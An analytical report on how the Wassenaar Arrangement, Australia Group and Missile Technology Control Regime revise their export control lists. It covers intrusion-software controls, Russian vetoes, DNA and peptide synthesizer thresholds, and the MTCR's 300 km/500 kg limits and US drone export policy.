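In December 2013 members added controls on tools for breaking into computers. The list defines "intrusion software", roughly, as software designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract or alter data or make the device run outside instructions. The new entries covered the hardware and software platforms that command and deliver intrusion software, the technology for those platforms, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. At the same plenary, members also added controls on systems that monitor traffic on internet networks. According to NTI, members had in mind surveillance and intelligence-gathering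 tools of the kind law enforcement agencies use.

The trouble came mainly from the control on technology for developing intrusion software. Security researchers look for flaws in programs so that the makers can fix them. To convince a maker that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker would exploit it or write a program that exploits it. This material is also useful for developing intrusion software, and sending it to another country is an export. A researcher might therefore have needed a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product, and the company's customers would have remained exposed while the researcher waited for the licence.

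These problems became clear after the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule in May 2015 to put the new controls into American law. In *Information Security Controls* (2021), published in the Federal Register, the bureau reported receiving almost 300 comments. Many commenters considered the entries too broad and technically inaccurate, and many objected to the licensing burden on legitimate transactions. Many also suggested that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research.

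The entry lacked the clear and objective specification that the regime's own criteria call for. A numeric threshold would probably not have fixed this, because a tool for attacking a network and a tool for testing its defences can do the same thing. They differ in whether the network's owner has given permission, which a tool's technical specifications do not show.

In March 2016 the US government acknowledged that members would have to renegotiate the text. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar that year but evidently didn't get all the changes they needed, since they had to return in 2017. The bureau does not say which states objected or why.

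Members agreed on three main changes in December 2017. They added the words "command and control" to the hardware and software entries, to target tools that can be used maliciously more precisely. They exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which dealt with the case of a researcher warning a foreign company. They also exempted products that only provide basic software updates and upgrades.

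The United States published its rule in October 2021, effective the following January. The rule included a licence exception that allows exports of these items to most destinations, with restrictions on certain governments and other users. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorisation. The US government made authorisation a condition on use because it could not be determined from the list entry.

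| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| US officials prepare a proposed rule | December 2013 – May 2015 | 17 |
| Public comments and the decision to renegotiate | May 2015 – March 2016 | 10 |
| Renegotiation among the members | March 2016 – December 2017 | 21 |
| US officials prepare the new rule | December 2017 – October 2021 | 46 |
| Delay before the rule takes effect | October 2021 – January 2022 | 3 |

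The process took 97 months, or just over eight years. Renegotiation took 21 of those months, including 12 added by missing the December 2016 plenary. American domestic procedure took far longer, so critics of consensus should not blame it for the full eight years.

Even so, the case shows why a badly worded entry is hard to correct under a consensus rule. Any member that is content with the wording can block a correction, just as any member could have blocked the entry before it was adopted. A government that finds a fault must either enforce text that it knows to be wrong or break its commitment to control everything on the list. The United States delayed implementing the 2013 text, which left American exporters free of the new controls while any member that had already implemented it was enforcing them.

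The delay also affected the entry on internet monitoring systems, which was part of the same proposed rule but drew far fewer comments. The United States did not adopt it until 2021 either. Separating it from the disputed entries might have saved several years.

Finding the fault before the 2013 plenary would have saved a lot of work. Members had agreed the text 17 months before American researchers got the chance to comment on their government's proposed rule. A regime can keep its negotiations confidential and still show draft wording to the people who would have to apply it.

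The wording may have changed again since then. NTI reports that the 2024 plenary updated the controls on intrusion software and internet monitoring, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) does not mention either.

### Russia's objections since 2022

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has been in open conflict with most of the other members since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western officials and researchers report that it has used the consensus rule to block new controls. The plenary chairs' statements for 2024 and 2025 do not mention failed proposals, so they do not confirm these reports.

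Brockmann and Héau report that in 2023 Russia blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. They cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary in charge of export controls. They also cite a Dutch minister who predicted that Russia might block a proposal on equipment for making advanced chips.

European officials have made similar statements. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to the National Law Review. By May, the Commission's top trade official, Valdis Dombrovskis, spoke of controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). His wording implies that the proposals had wide support among the other members. WorldECR's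 *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a European Parliament research briefing that makes the same point.

The most recent account is *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to the summary, a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions. SIPRI's view carries some weight because its researchers follow the regimes closely and have spoken at Australia Group and MTCR events.

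These accounts are consistent, but several of them probably come from remarks by the same American and European officials, whose governments had their own reasons to blame Russia. The claim that Russia blocked some additions is well supported, but it is much less clear how many it blocked and whether any other state also objected.

Russia's own account is available only second-hand. CSIS says Russia aims to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it" and to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests". These general aims do not explain its objection to any particular entry.

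Russia has a clear motive to block updates, because a new Wassenaar entry can become a new sanction on Russia once the EU copies it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech good enough?* concludes that Russia protects itself from broader sanctions by preventing updates. This protection is incomplete, since many states have adopted the blocked controls on their own. The other members can't remove Russia, because the regime has no procedure for expulsion, and CSIS notes that any such decision would need the agreement of all 42 states, including Russia.

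Some of the difficulty predates the war or is unrelated to it. By 2023, members had already been discussing key emerging technologies for several years, and Brockmann and Héau also attribute the difficulty to how fast these fields change.

### Whether members can still add controls

The plenaries since the invasion are a test of whether consensus now permits clarifications and relaxations but stops additions. The table combines the chairs' statements for 2024 and 2025 with the accounts of NTI, Brockmann and Héau, the Bulletin and SIPRI.

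| Plenary | Additions | Other changes | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; submarine propulsion | Updates to existing entries | None identified |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Clarifications on sonar, optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption | Quantum technologies |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft and their components; technology for producing certain metal alloy powders | Clarifications on submersible vehicles, directed energy weapons and chip substrates | Quantum computers; metal additive manufacturing equipment |
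| 2025 | None named | Revisions on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites; two groups of items deleted | Several unnamed additions |

The claim is false as a general rule. Members adopted new controls at each of the first three plenaries after the invasion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes a weaker claim, that members could not agree on any "significant" additions in the 2023 and 2024 cycles. This is easier to defend, but it depends on what counts as significant. A control on sub-orbital spacecraft matters to the few companies that build them, but it affects far less trade than a control on advanced chips would.

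Additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, shows that members can agree on controls for one part of a field but not another. According to the Bulletin, proposals to control equipment that prints metal parts did not move forward. In December 2024, however, members agreed to control technology for producing metal alloy powders used in high-performance printing. It is unclear from the published results whether the powder entry was what remained of a broader proposal or a separate proposal from the start.

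The 2025 plenary fits the original claim best. The Wassenaar Arrangement's chair reported entries that members had updated, clarified or removed, and named no new controls. The laser changes included the higher power limits that later appeared in the EU list. But revising an entry can also bring new goods under control if the wording becomes broader. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists certain heat-resistant ceramic composites among the EU's new or expanded controls for 2026. Since the chair had reported a revision on ceramic composites, members may well have agreed this expansion by consensus. The match doesn't prove it, because Mondaq does not separate the plenary's changes from those that EU states accepted afterwards. A reviewer could check by comparing the regime's 2024 and 2025 lists entry by entry.

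Wassenaar members can still add controls in less contested areas, but they have been unable to do so for quantum computers and, probably, for advanced chips and the equipment to make them. This conclusion rests on a small sample of four plenaries. No public count exists of proposals that failed before 2022, so it is impossible to say how much the success rate has fallen.

Relaxations may pass more easily because Russia has less reason to oppose them. If members delete an entry and the EU follows, the item may also drop out of sanctions that refer to the list. Exporters in other member states also benefit from relaxations. If this pattern continues, members will keep relaxing controls that are too broad, while gaps in coverage grow for the technologies that many of them most want to control.

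The next evidence should come from the December 2026 plenary, which was due to meet under a South Korean chair. No outcome was publicly known as of 4 December 2026. In late November, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the lists agreed in December 2025 as current. A new entry for quantum computers or advanced chips would be the clearest sign that the deadlock had eased.

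## Updating the lists of the Australia Group

The Australia Group also decides by consensus, and it has one more possible objector than the Wassenaar Arrangement because the EU has full voting rights. It has nevertheless kept adding new technologies to its lists since 2022, and Brockmann considers it the most consistent of the export control regimes at agreeing on list changes. Its five lists cover precursors (ingredients of chemical weapons), chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens.

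### Two meetings a year and a silence procedure

National experts use the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting to follow new developments. The Australia Group once convened such experts only when a technical topic was on the agenda, but later made the meeting permanent. Licensing and policy officials then consider proposals in the Implementation Meeting, which makes most decisions on list changes. It decides by consensus, usually without the plenary's approval.

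The group holds its plenary in June or July and usually one other meeting, called an intersessional, in January or February. Suppose the gaps between meetings are five and seven months. An official who notices a problem at a random moment then waits on average:

(5² + 7²) ÷ (2 × 12) ≈ 3.1 months

With one meeting a year, the average would be six months. Neither figure includes the time needed to prepare a proposal.

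Members can also finish a decision after a meeting has ended. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021), they accept a measure provisionally at a plenary or intersessional meeting and then put it through a silence procedure. They used this procedure after the intersessional meetings of February 2015 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016) and February 2020 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). They also used it in 2017 and 2021, when adoption came between six and 14 weeks after the meeting.

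The group's own documents confirm only indirectly that it uses a silence procedure to change its lists. Its listing factors, its current list of biological equipment and its plenary statements for 2025 and 2026 don't mention one. According to Brockmann, its membership rules do include one, but for deciding whether to open proceedings on an application. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is dated 12 March, between the January intersessional and the June plenary, which would fit a decision completed by silence. The American rules are better evidence, because US officials took part in the decisions and had to explain their legal basis. It is safe to conclude that the group uses the procedure for list changes, though Brockmann describes this as occasional.

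Every member keeps its veto under a silence procedure. The procedure saves time when a delegation needs to consult its ministries at home, since the group doesn't have to wait until the next meeting for the answer. A government with no strong view can also let a proposal pass by doing nothing.

### The factors for listing

Members updated their listing factors at the meetings of 3–7 June 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024). The Australia Group publishes four, which apply to adding, changing and removing items:

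1. whether anyone has used, made, transferred or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons;
2. whether the item has significant potential for such use;
3. whether a control would hinder the spread, development, production or use of these weapons;
4. whether governments could implement and enforce the control at a reasonable economic and administrative cost.

The group calls the factors neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so members are as free to object as they are under Wassenaar's criteria. The two sets differ mainly in emphasis. Wassenaar has a separate criterion for availability outside the member states, while an Australia Group member would probably have to raise it under the third factor, by arguing that a control achieves little if others sell the same item. Under the first factor, past misuse is also a reason to list an item, even a common one.

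The group has a milder option for items below a control threshold. Its biological equipment list ends with goods that experts want governments to mention when they brief industry. For example, controls apply to fermenters of 20 litres or more, but the experts also want companies to watch for bulk orders of smaller ones. This makes it harder for a buyer to avoid attention by staying just below the limit.

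### The limit for nucleic acid synthesizers

A nucleic acid synthesizer builds chains of DNA or RNA from smaller units called bases. Officials proposed the first limit on these machines at an intersessional meeting in Buenos Aires on 15 February 2017, and members adopted it that April by raising no objection. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of the February 2017 Australia Group (AG) Intersessional Decisions* (2018), it applied to partly or fully automated machines designed to make continuous chains longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent in a single run. The stated reason was that such machines could generate pathogens and toxins without the user acquiring any controlled organism or genetic material. Buyers might therefore have used them to avoid the older controls on those materials.

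Members extended the control to software in 2021. At an online meeting in May, they provisionally agreed to cover programs that are designed for the listed machines and are capable of designing and building working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The decision became final on 6 August, according to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Final Rule Expanding Controls on Export of Biotechnology Software* (2021). One respondent to a US public consultation had objected to the words "capable of", because an exporter might not know everything a program could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have been far too narrow.

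The lower limit appears in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), dated 1 October. The entry covers automated machines designed to make chains longer than 500 bases and has no error-rate condition. The list does not identify the meeting at which members agreed the change. The most likely is the July 2025 plenary in Sydney, after which the Australia Group (2025) announced updates and additions to its lists. Members could also have agreed it at the January intersessional in Bucharest, or by raising no objection after either meeting.

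The original limit therefore lasted about eight years. The present entry covers machines that the 2017 entry did not, such as one that makes chains of 1,000 bases or one that makes chains of 2,000 bases with a 6 per cent error rate.

The group has said publicly only that its 2025 changes respond to "emerging threats", not why members chose 500 or dropped the error rate. They may have decided that machines below the old limit could already contribute to the danger they had identified in 2017. Dropping the error rate also makes the entry easier to apply, since an error rate can depend on how a maker runs the test.

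### Why this limit fell while computer limits rose

Wassenaar members raised the computer limit because they wanted to control unusual machines, and ordinary machines kept getting faster. The synthesizer limit seems to be based instead on the length of a dangerous organism's genetic material, which does not change when laboratory equipment improves. But better software and supporting equipment can make a modest synthesizer more useful than it was in 2017, and wider sales can give more people access to one. Members may then have to lower the limit to keep the same protection.

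If ordinary products have improved, a threshold chosen because few products exceeded it should probably go up, while one chosen to mark a fixed level of danger should stay where it is or come down. Reviewers therefore need to know why each threshold was chosen, and a list of AI emergency triggers could record the reason next to each one.

Lowering a limit has drawbacks. If synthesizers keep improving, a limit of 500 bases will cover a growing share of ordinary laboratory equipment, and foreign suppliers may offer the same machines without a licence. Members would then have to accept controlling ordinary equipment or find another parameter that separates the worrying machines from the rest. One downward revision in eight years is too little evidence to show which they would choose.

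### Novichok precursors and peptide synthesizers

In 2019, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichok nerve agents to its schedules, and in February 2020 the Australia Group added precursors to its own list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) gives the February date without mentioning Novichok by name, but the timing makes it very likely that the two changes were connected. The group's change covered ingredients that a weapons programme might try to buy abroad, whereas the treaty change covered the agents themselves.

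At the June 2023 plenary, Australia Group members added another chemical that is useful for making the precursors they had listed in 2020. That chemical had stayed off the list for more than three years after those precursors were added, even though the group was already concerned about them. Reviewers who add an item should also check what buyers would need to make it themselves.

Peptide synthesizers are a more typical case of advancing technology. These machines build peptides, which are short chains of amino acids (longer chains form proteins). Members agreed to control automated ones at the June 2024 plenary. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the machines had become faster and could now make chains of more than 100 amino acids, and most of the protein toxins on the control list are longer than that.

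The entry nevertheless sets no limit on peptide length. It covers machines that can make at least 1 millimole of peptide (a millimole is a measure of the number of molecules), based on the combined capacity of the largest vessels that can run in parallel. A machine with eight vessels of 0.15 millimoles each would reach 1.2 millimoles and need a licence, so a maker cannot avoid the control by dividing the output among small vessels. The threshold measures quantity, although the stated concern was mainly about which peptides a machine can make. Members may have preferred quantity because it separates production equipment from small research machines.

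The United States asked for public comments on peptide synthesizers in September 2022, 21 months before the group agreed on the entry. The US had also consulted on the synthesizer software six months before the group considered it. Both consultations came early enough to influence the wording, unlike the US consultation on Wassenaar's intrusion software controls.

The table shows the changes that the Bureau of Industry and Security reports for four consecutive meetings.

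| Meeting | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, February 2023 | Common definition of the detection limit for toxic gas monitors | Clarification |
| Paris, June 2023 | One precursor and one toxin added; the entry for botulinum toxins limited to neurotoxins | Additions and a narrowing |
| Berlin, January 2024 | Single-use centrifugal separators | Addition |
| Paris, June 2024 | Automated peptide synthesizers | Addition |

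The change to the gas monitor entry kept the threshold at 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre. Members had been applying it differently to instruments whose background noise was close to that level. They agreed that a monitor counts as detecting a substance when its signal is more than three times the standard deviation of its readings on a blank sample.

The entry for separators shows that a control can go out of date even when its numerical threshold is still sound. The old entry covered machines that handle more than 100 litres per hour, but only if they had features such as polished metal parts and could be sterilised with steam. Disposable machines don't need these features, so members kept the flow rate and added a separate description for the disposable type.

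### What the group says about AI

The plenary statements of the Australia Group (2025, 2026) say in almost the same words that members discussed emerging technology, including AI, and noted "both its benefits and risks". Both statements also mention new ways of producing chemicals and the convergence of chemistry and biology, but neither announces a control on AI.

The 2021 software entry would probably not cover most AI models that can design genetic sequences. It applies only to software designed for a listed synthesizer, and the group exempts software in the public domain, which includes programs released without restrictions on further sharing. The group would need new wording to control such models, and it has not said publicly whether any member has proposed any.

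### How far membership explains the difference from Wassenaar

Russia's absence may help explain why the Australia Group finds agreement more easily than Wassenaar, which has almost the same number of members. Russia belongs to every other export control regime and has reportedly blocked several additions in Wassenaar since 2022. In 2026 Australia Group members expressed concern about Russia's alleged part in the poisoning of Alexei Navalny and discussed its chemical and biological weapons activities. If Russia had been a member, it could have vetoed any list change proposed in response.

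Russia's absence is a weaker explanation for the years before 2022. Wassenaar members, including Russia, agreed to many changes in that period, such as the seven increases in the computer limit.

The group's narrower subject probably helps as well. All its members belong to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, so they share an aim that none can openly reject. Wassenaar members, by contrast, lawfully make and sell conventional arms, often in competition with one another. The group's controls can also affect little trade. US officials expected about 40 licence applications a year for peptide synthesizers, whereas controls on advanced chips affect a major industry.

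Membership seems to explain most of the gap that has opened between the Australia Group and Wassenaar since 2022, while the group's narrower subject helps explain why it was able to agree on updates before then. Comparing the two can't cleanly separate these effects, because they differ in both membership and subject. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a better test, since it has a narrow subject and includes Russia.

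Having like-minded members doesn't guarantee that the Australia Group will act quickly. Brockmann notes that some analysts had expected more frequent results from the group, and that it has had no major reform in the past ten years. Members may hesitate to control a new technology because they want to support research or avoid losing business to foreign suppliers.

### The objection that a small group writes rules for everyone

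Many states outside the group use its lists in their own laws, although they cannot vote on them or attend the confidential discussions. In the early years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned states argued that its promise of economic cooperation ruled out such export controls. China has revived the complaint through UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024, which many states understood as criticism of the export control regimes. Kazakhstan voted for all three, even though it was then the only non-member that had formally committed to follow the group's guidelines and lists.

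The group replies that its controls help states carry out the weapons treaties and that its guidelines commit members not to impede legitimate trade. It publishes its lists and listing factors, and describes the lists as a "common good" available to all. Supporters can also point to UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have effective export controls. Non-members can decide whether to use the group's lists to meet that requirement.

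These replies answer the charge of secrecy fairly well, but not the complaint that non-members have no vote. Admitting more states would give them one, but each new member could also veto decisions. The group has been cautious, admitting only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) since 2007. A state can instead become an "adherent" by declaring that it will follow the group's rules, which needs no member's approval. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. Adherents receive briefings and help but have no vote.

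Brockmann recommends seeking more adherents and better regional representation without relaxing the membership criteria. The group could go further and invite non-members to comment on draft entries before it adopts them. This would give them some influence over the lists but no veto. The American consultations suggest that a proposal can be public while members are still negotiating it.

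## Revising the missile control list while its main limits stay fixed

Experts from the Missile Technology Control Regime's member states, including Russia, have revised the details of its list many times. The list's two best-known numbers, 300 km and 500 kg, have not changed since the regime began in 1987.

### Two categories and two numbers

Payload and range limits divide the regime's control list, called the annex, into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, and the facilities for producing them. The regime's guidelines commit members to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items and rule out exports of the production facilities altogether. Everything else is in Category II, and members review those exports case by case.

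Both numbers came from an American defence department working group that met on 3 June 1983. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes an account by Richard Speier, one of the US negotiators. A staff member at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload likely from the countries of concern would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg, and the group chose a figure near the bottom of that estimate. It based the range on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. Missiles kept well behind the border there would need a range of about 300 km to hit targets far beyond it. The group also suggested an accuracy of 10 km, but the current entries for complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft have no accuracy test.

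These limits, like the Australia Group's limit for DNA synthesizers, are based on a level of danger rather than the state of the market in 1983. Better aircraft engines do not make a crude nuclear warhead any heavier, so there was no obvious reason to raise the limits as technology advanced. The limits can still go out of date if many aircraft that nobody would choose for delivering a nuclear weapon come to exceed both.

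### Trading range against payload

A missile can usually fly farther with a lighter load, so its maker could advertise whichever pair of figures looks harmless. The MTCR annex requires governments to take this trade-off into account when they review an export. A simplified calculation shows why:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after burning) − losses

range ≈ final speed² ÷ g

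Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 0.00981 km/s². The second formula assumes a 45-degree trajectory over flat ground. A hypothetical missile might have an empty mass of 1,000 kg, 3,000 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2.2 km/s, and lose 0.4 km/s to gravity and air resistance whatever its payload.

| Payload (kg) | Mass at launch (kg) | Mass after burning (kg) | Final speed (km/s) | Range (km) |
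|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1.62 | 266 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 2.02 | 415 |
| 300 | 4,300 | 1,300 | 2.23 | 508 |

This missile is in Category I because it can carry 500 kg over 415 km. That would still be true if its maker described it as a 1,000 kg missile, with a range below the limit, or as a 300 kg missile, with a payload below the limit. In practice, a different warhead might require changes to the structure or guidance, and a licensing official would have to judge whether the buyer could make them.

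The definition of payload similarly prevents a maker from bringing a cruise missile's payload under 500 kg by counting parts of it as airframe. The payload includes the arming and fuzing mechanisms, as well as any warhead supports that can be removed without weakening the vehicle.

For an uncrewed aircraft, range means the distance it can fly one way at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. A surveillance drone with a range of 300 km may be useful only within 150 km of its base, because it has to fly back. The definition suits weapons that do not return, but it overstates what reusable aircraft can do in normal service.

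### The extension to chemical and biological weapons

The regime originally dealt only with missiles for nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological agents. Such payloads can weigh much less than 500 kg. According to *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018), members responded with three changes in 1992 and 1993. They extended the regime's purpose to all weapons of mass destruction. They applied the presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government judges is meant to deliver such weapons. They also added Item 19 to Category II, which requires a licence for complete systems with a range of 300 km or more, whatever their payload.

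The members kept the 500 kg limit and added rules around it rather than lowering it, although it no longer matched the regime's purpose. A missile that can carry at most 200 kg over 400 km now needs a licence, but the presumption of denial applies only if the exporting government has reason to suspect the buyer. Like a catch-all, this rule works only when governments have good information.

### How often experts revise the annex

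The regime's Technical Experts Meeting handles the detailed entries. Notices on the regime's website record seven revisions between October 2016 and October 2019, or one every six months on average. Murphy (2016) reports that members agreed to eight changes at a meeting in Busan, including new controls on ceramic composites for very high temperatures and on combustion chambers and nozzles for rocket motors that burn gel propellants. Murphy (2017) reports that the next revision changed entries for jet engines, satellite navigation receivers and gravity meters, and that members added the gel propellant motors themselves that October.

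The 2018 revisions added hydroxylammonium nitrate, a propellant ingredient (Murphy 2018), and then detonation engines, which Murphy reported in December. In May 2019, the experts mostly clarified the wording on engines (Murphy 2019). Murphy also reports that at Auckland in October, they revised the accuracy parameters for missile guidance and the description of the subsystems that steer a rocket by redirecting its thrust.

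Three of these revisions came between the Dublin plenary of October 2017 and the next one, in Auckland in October 2019. The MTCR's *32nd Plenary Meeting* (2019) confirms that the Auckland plenary reviewed the whole period since Dublin. The experts' work evidently did not have to wait for a plenary, whereas Wassenaar members normally approve list changes once a year.

More recent editions vary greatly in how much they change. The June 2023 MTCR edition marks changes in 13 places in the control text, and in the list of acronyms. The November 2023 edition marks one change, for vibration test equipment, and the 14 March 2024 edition marks one for maraging steel, a very strong alloy. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), an EU document from November 2025, still cites the March 2024 edition as its source for missile controls. The annex page of the MTCR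 (2024) lists a version updated in April 2024 as current, which is presumably the same text. No later edition is publicly known.

The regime works by consensus, so Russia must have accepted the changes of 2023 and 2024, or at least not objected to them. Russia's continued membership after the invasion of Ukraine did not, therefore, stop technical revision entirely. The small number of changes since June 2023 could mean that members have blocked more proposals or that they have made fewer. The published editions do not record failed proposals, so they can't show which explanation is right.

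### Drones under limits written for missiles

From the start, the regime's definition of an uncrewed aircraft covered target and reconnaissance drones as well as cruise missiles. This mattered more once companies began to build drones the size of small aeroplanes. Some of these exceed both limits, although they fly slowly and land after each mission. Members had to apply a presumption of denial to exports of these drones, while manufacturers outside the regime could sell similar aircraft freely.

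The United States presented a paper on the problem at the 2017 plenary and made a formal proposal in March 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The proposal would have treated some Category I drones as Category II if their maximum speed was below a set value. It included a method for determining that speed, which the annex lacked. It also defined "cruise missile", since cruise missiles were to remain under the stricter rule.

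*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), written by the State Department official responsible for the policy, gives the speed as 800 km/h. Ford explains that this was slower than known cruise missiles and most advanced uncrewed combat aircraft, but faster than many surveillance drones. Exporters would have taken a drone's maximum speed from existing airworthiness standards. After other members objected, American negotiators lowered the value to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below cruise missiles, and excluded drones specially designed for stealth.

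Members discussed the idea at five technical experts' meetings, two meetings of another regime forum and two plenaries. A revised version went to the Auckland plenary in October 2019, where the experts updated guidance accuracy but members did not agree on drones. Ford wrote that many members supported the proposal and that "foot-dragging by some" had stopped it. Presumably with Russia in mind, he remarked that even a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block a reform, but he did not name the states that had objected.

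On 24 July 2020, President Trump announced that the United States would apply a speed criterion unilaterally. The policy set the limit at 800 km/h, not the 700 km/h offered in the negotiations. Ford explains that the policy excluded cruise missiles anyway, so the extra gap left by the lower limit was unnecessary. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* reports that the White House described the aircraft as ones that "cannot travel faster than" 800 km/h. On 12 January 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) wrote the policy into the rules for civil and dual-use exports. It requires a maximum true airspeed of "less than 800 km/hr", so a drone with a top speed of exactly 800 km/h would fit the White House description but not meet the rule.

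The rule left the drones in Category I and changed only how officials review applications to export them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *UAV Policy FAQs* confirm that the drones' classification on the US list stayed the same. Officials would still presume denial if they thought a buyer wanted a drone to deliver weapons of mass destruction or might divert it to that use.

The Biden administration kept this policy. In January 2025 it also told agencies to be more flexible about certain Category I military exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. CSIS notes that this instruction covered missiles as well as drones but kept the presumption of denial.

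The State Department went further on 15 September 2025, announcing that it would review drone exports much like exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reports that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The 2020 policy already covered the Reaper, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, so the speed criterion had not been enough to make such sales routine. CSIS blames the State Department's non-proliferation offices, which it says added delays and conditions when they carried out the 2020 policy.

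### Whether reinterpretation is a good way to update

Reinterpretation is quicker than negotiation. The 2020 policy was published in the Federal Register less than six months after it was announced, whereas more than two years of negotiation had produced no agreement. Ford argues that the policy also served the regime's purpose, because refusing to sell slow drones left the market to suppliers who attach fewer conditions. In his view, rules based on fixed technical parameters work less well as technology advances, and a regime that can't adapt may break down.

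He also maintains that the policy was consistent with the guidelines, because they set a presumption rather than a prohibition and leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned. This reading is fair but incomplete. The guidelines also say that members may export Category I items only on "rare occasions", and deciding in advance to treat a whole class of aircraft more leniently looks more like an amendment than a series of exceptions. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected only 20 more licence applications a year, so the immediate effect on civil exports was probably small.

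Critics worry mainly about precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in February 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. He was talking about a change agreed by the members, but his argument applies at least as strongly to a change one member makes alone. If the United States can decide that speed matters, another member can choose a criterion that suits its own exporters.

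Some evidence supports the first part of this warning. CSIS calls the 2025 change welcome but "wholly insufficient" and wants the United States to supply missiles as well as drones to its partners as a matter of policy. It is less clear whether other members will follow the American example. The National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) described their response as an open question shortly after the announcement.

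The evidence on the danger from the drones is also mixed. The Congressional Research Service notes long-standing fears that a buyer could convert drones into cruise missiles, but it also cites two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, that played down the risk. It says the effect of the 2020 speed criterion on the spread of weapons of mass destruction is unclear.

The American change of 2020 is a better model for updating a list than the 2025 one. It stated a parameter, a threshold and the cases where the old presumption still applied, so other governments could examine or copy it. According to the National Law Review, the technical parameters of the 2025 policy were still unresolved. Other members could not easily tell from the announcement which drones the United States would now sell, or to whom.

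A member can interpret its own commitments more loosely, but even a precise reinterpretation can't oblige other members to control something new. A loose reading of a list of AI emergency triggers could also be hard to detect. Other governments can eventually see that a state has sold a large drone, but they may never learn of an AI incident that a state has decided not to report.

### Why the headline numbers are harder to change

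Changing the limits for maraging steel affects the companies that make it and the officials who license it. A change to the 300 km range or 500 kg payload limit would affect how members treat complete missiles, which the regime exists to control. More ministries would want a say, and a concession would be far more visible at home. That alone could explain why members agreed on guidance accuracy in Auckland but not on drones.

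Spector describes how diplomats also used the 300/500 standard outside the annex, in agreements with other states. In 2001, South Korea agreed with the United States to a 300 km ceiling on its offensive missiles, which the two governments later raised. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its Category I missiles. In several cases, the United States supported an application to join the regime only if the applicant eliminated such missiles. The UN Security Council used the annex to define which missile-related items to embargo for Iran and North Korea. A government that proposes a new headline number therefore has to consider how it would affect promises other states made under the old one.

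Negotiators can also defend a round, familiar number more easily than a new one. If members raised the payload limit to 600 kg to free one aircraft, the maker of a slightly larger one could ask for 700. Members would need a new reason for choosing any particular figure, whereas everybody already accepts the old one. This may be why even the United States never proposed changing either number for drones and instead tried to add speed as a further test.

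A later American rule relied on the old limits again. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department made it easier to export certain long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to close partners (Federal Register, 2026). The department wrote that export controls had "not kept pace" with the commercial drone market. But it excluded from the new licence exception any of these aircraft that can deliver at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km.

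## Amending the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

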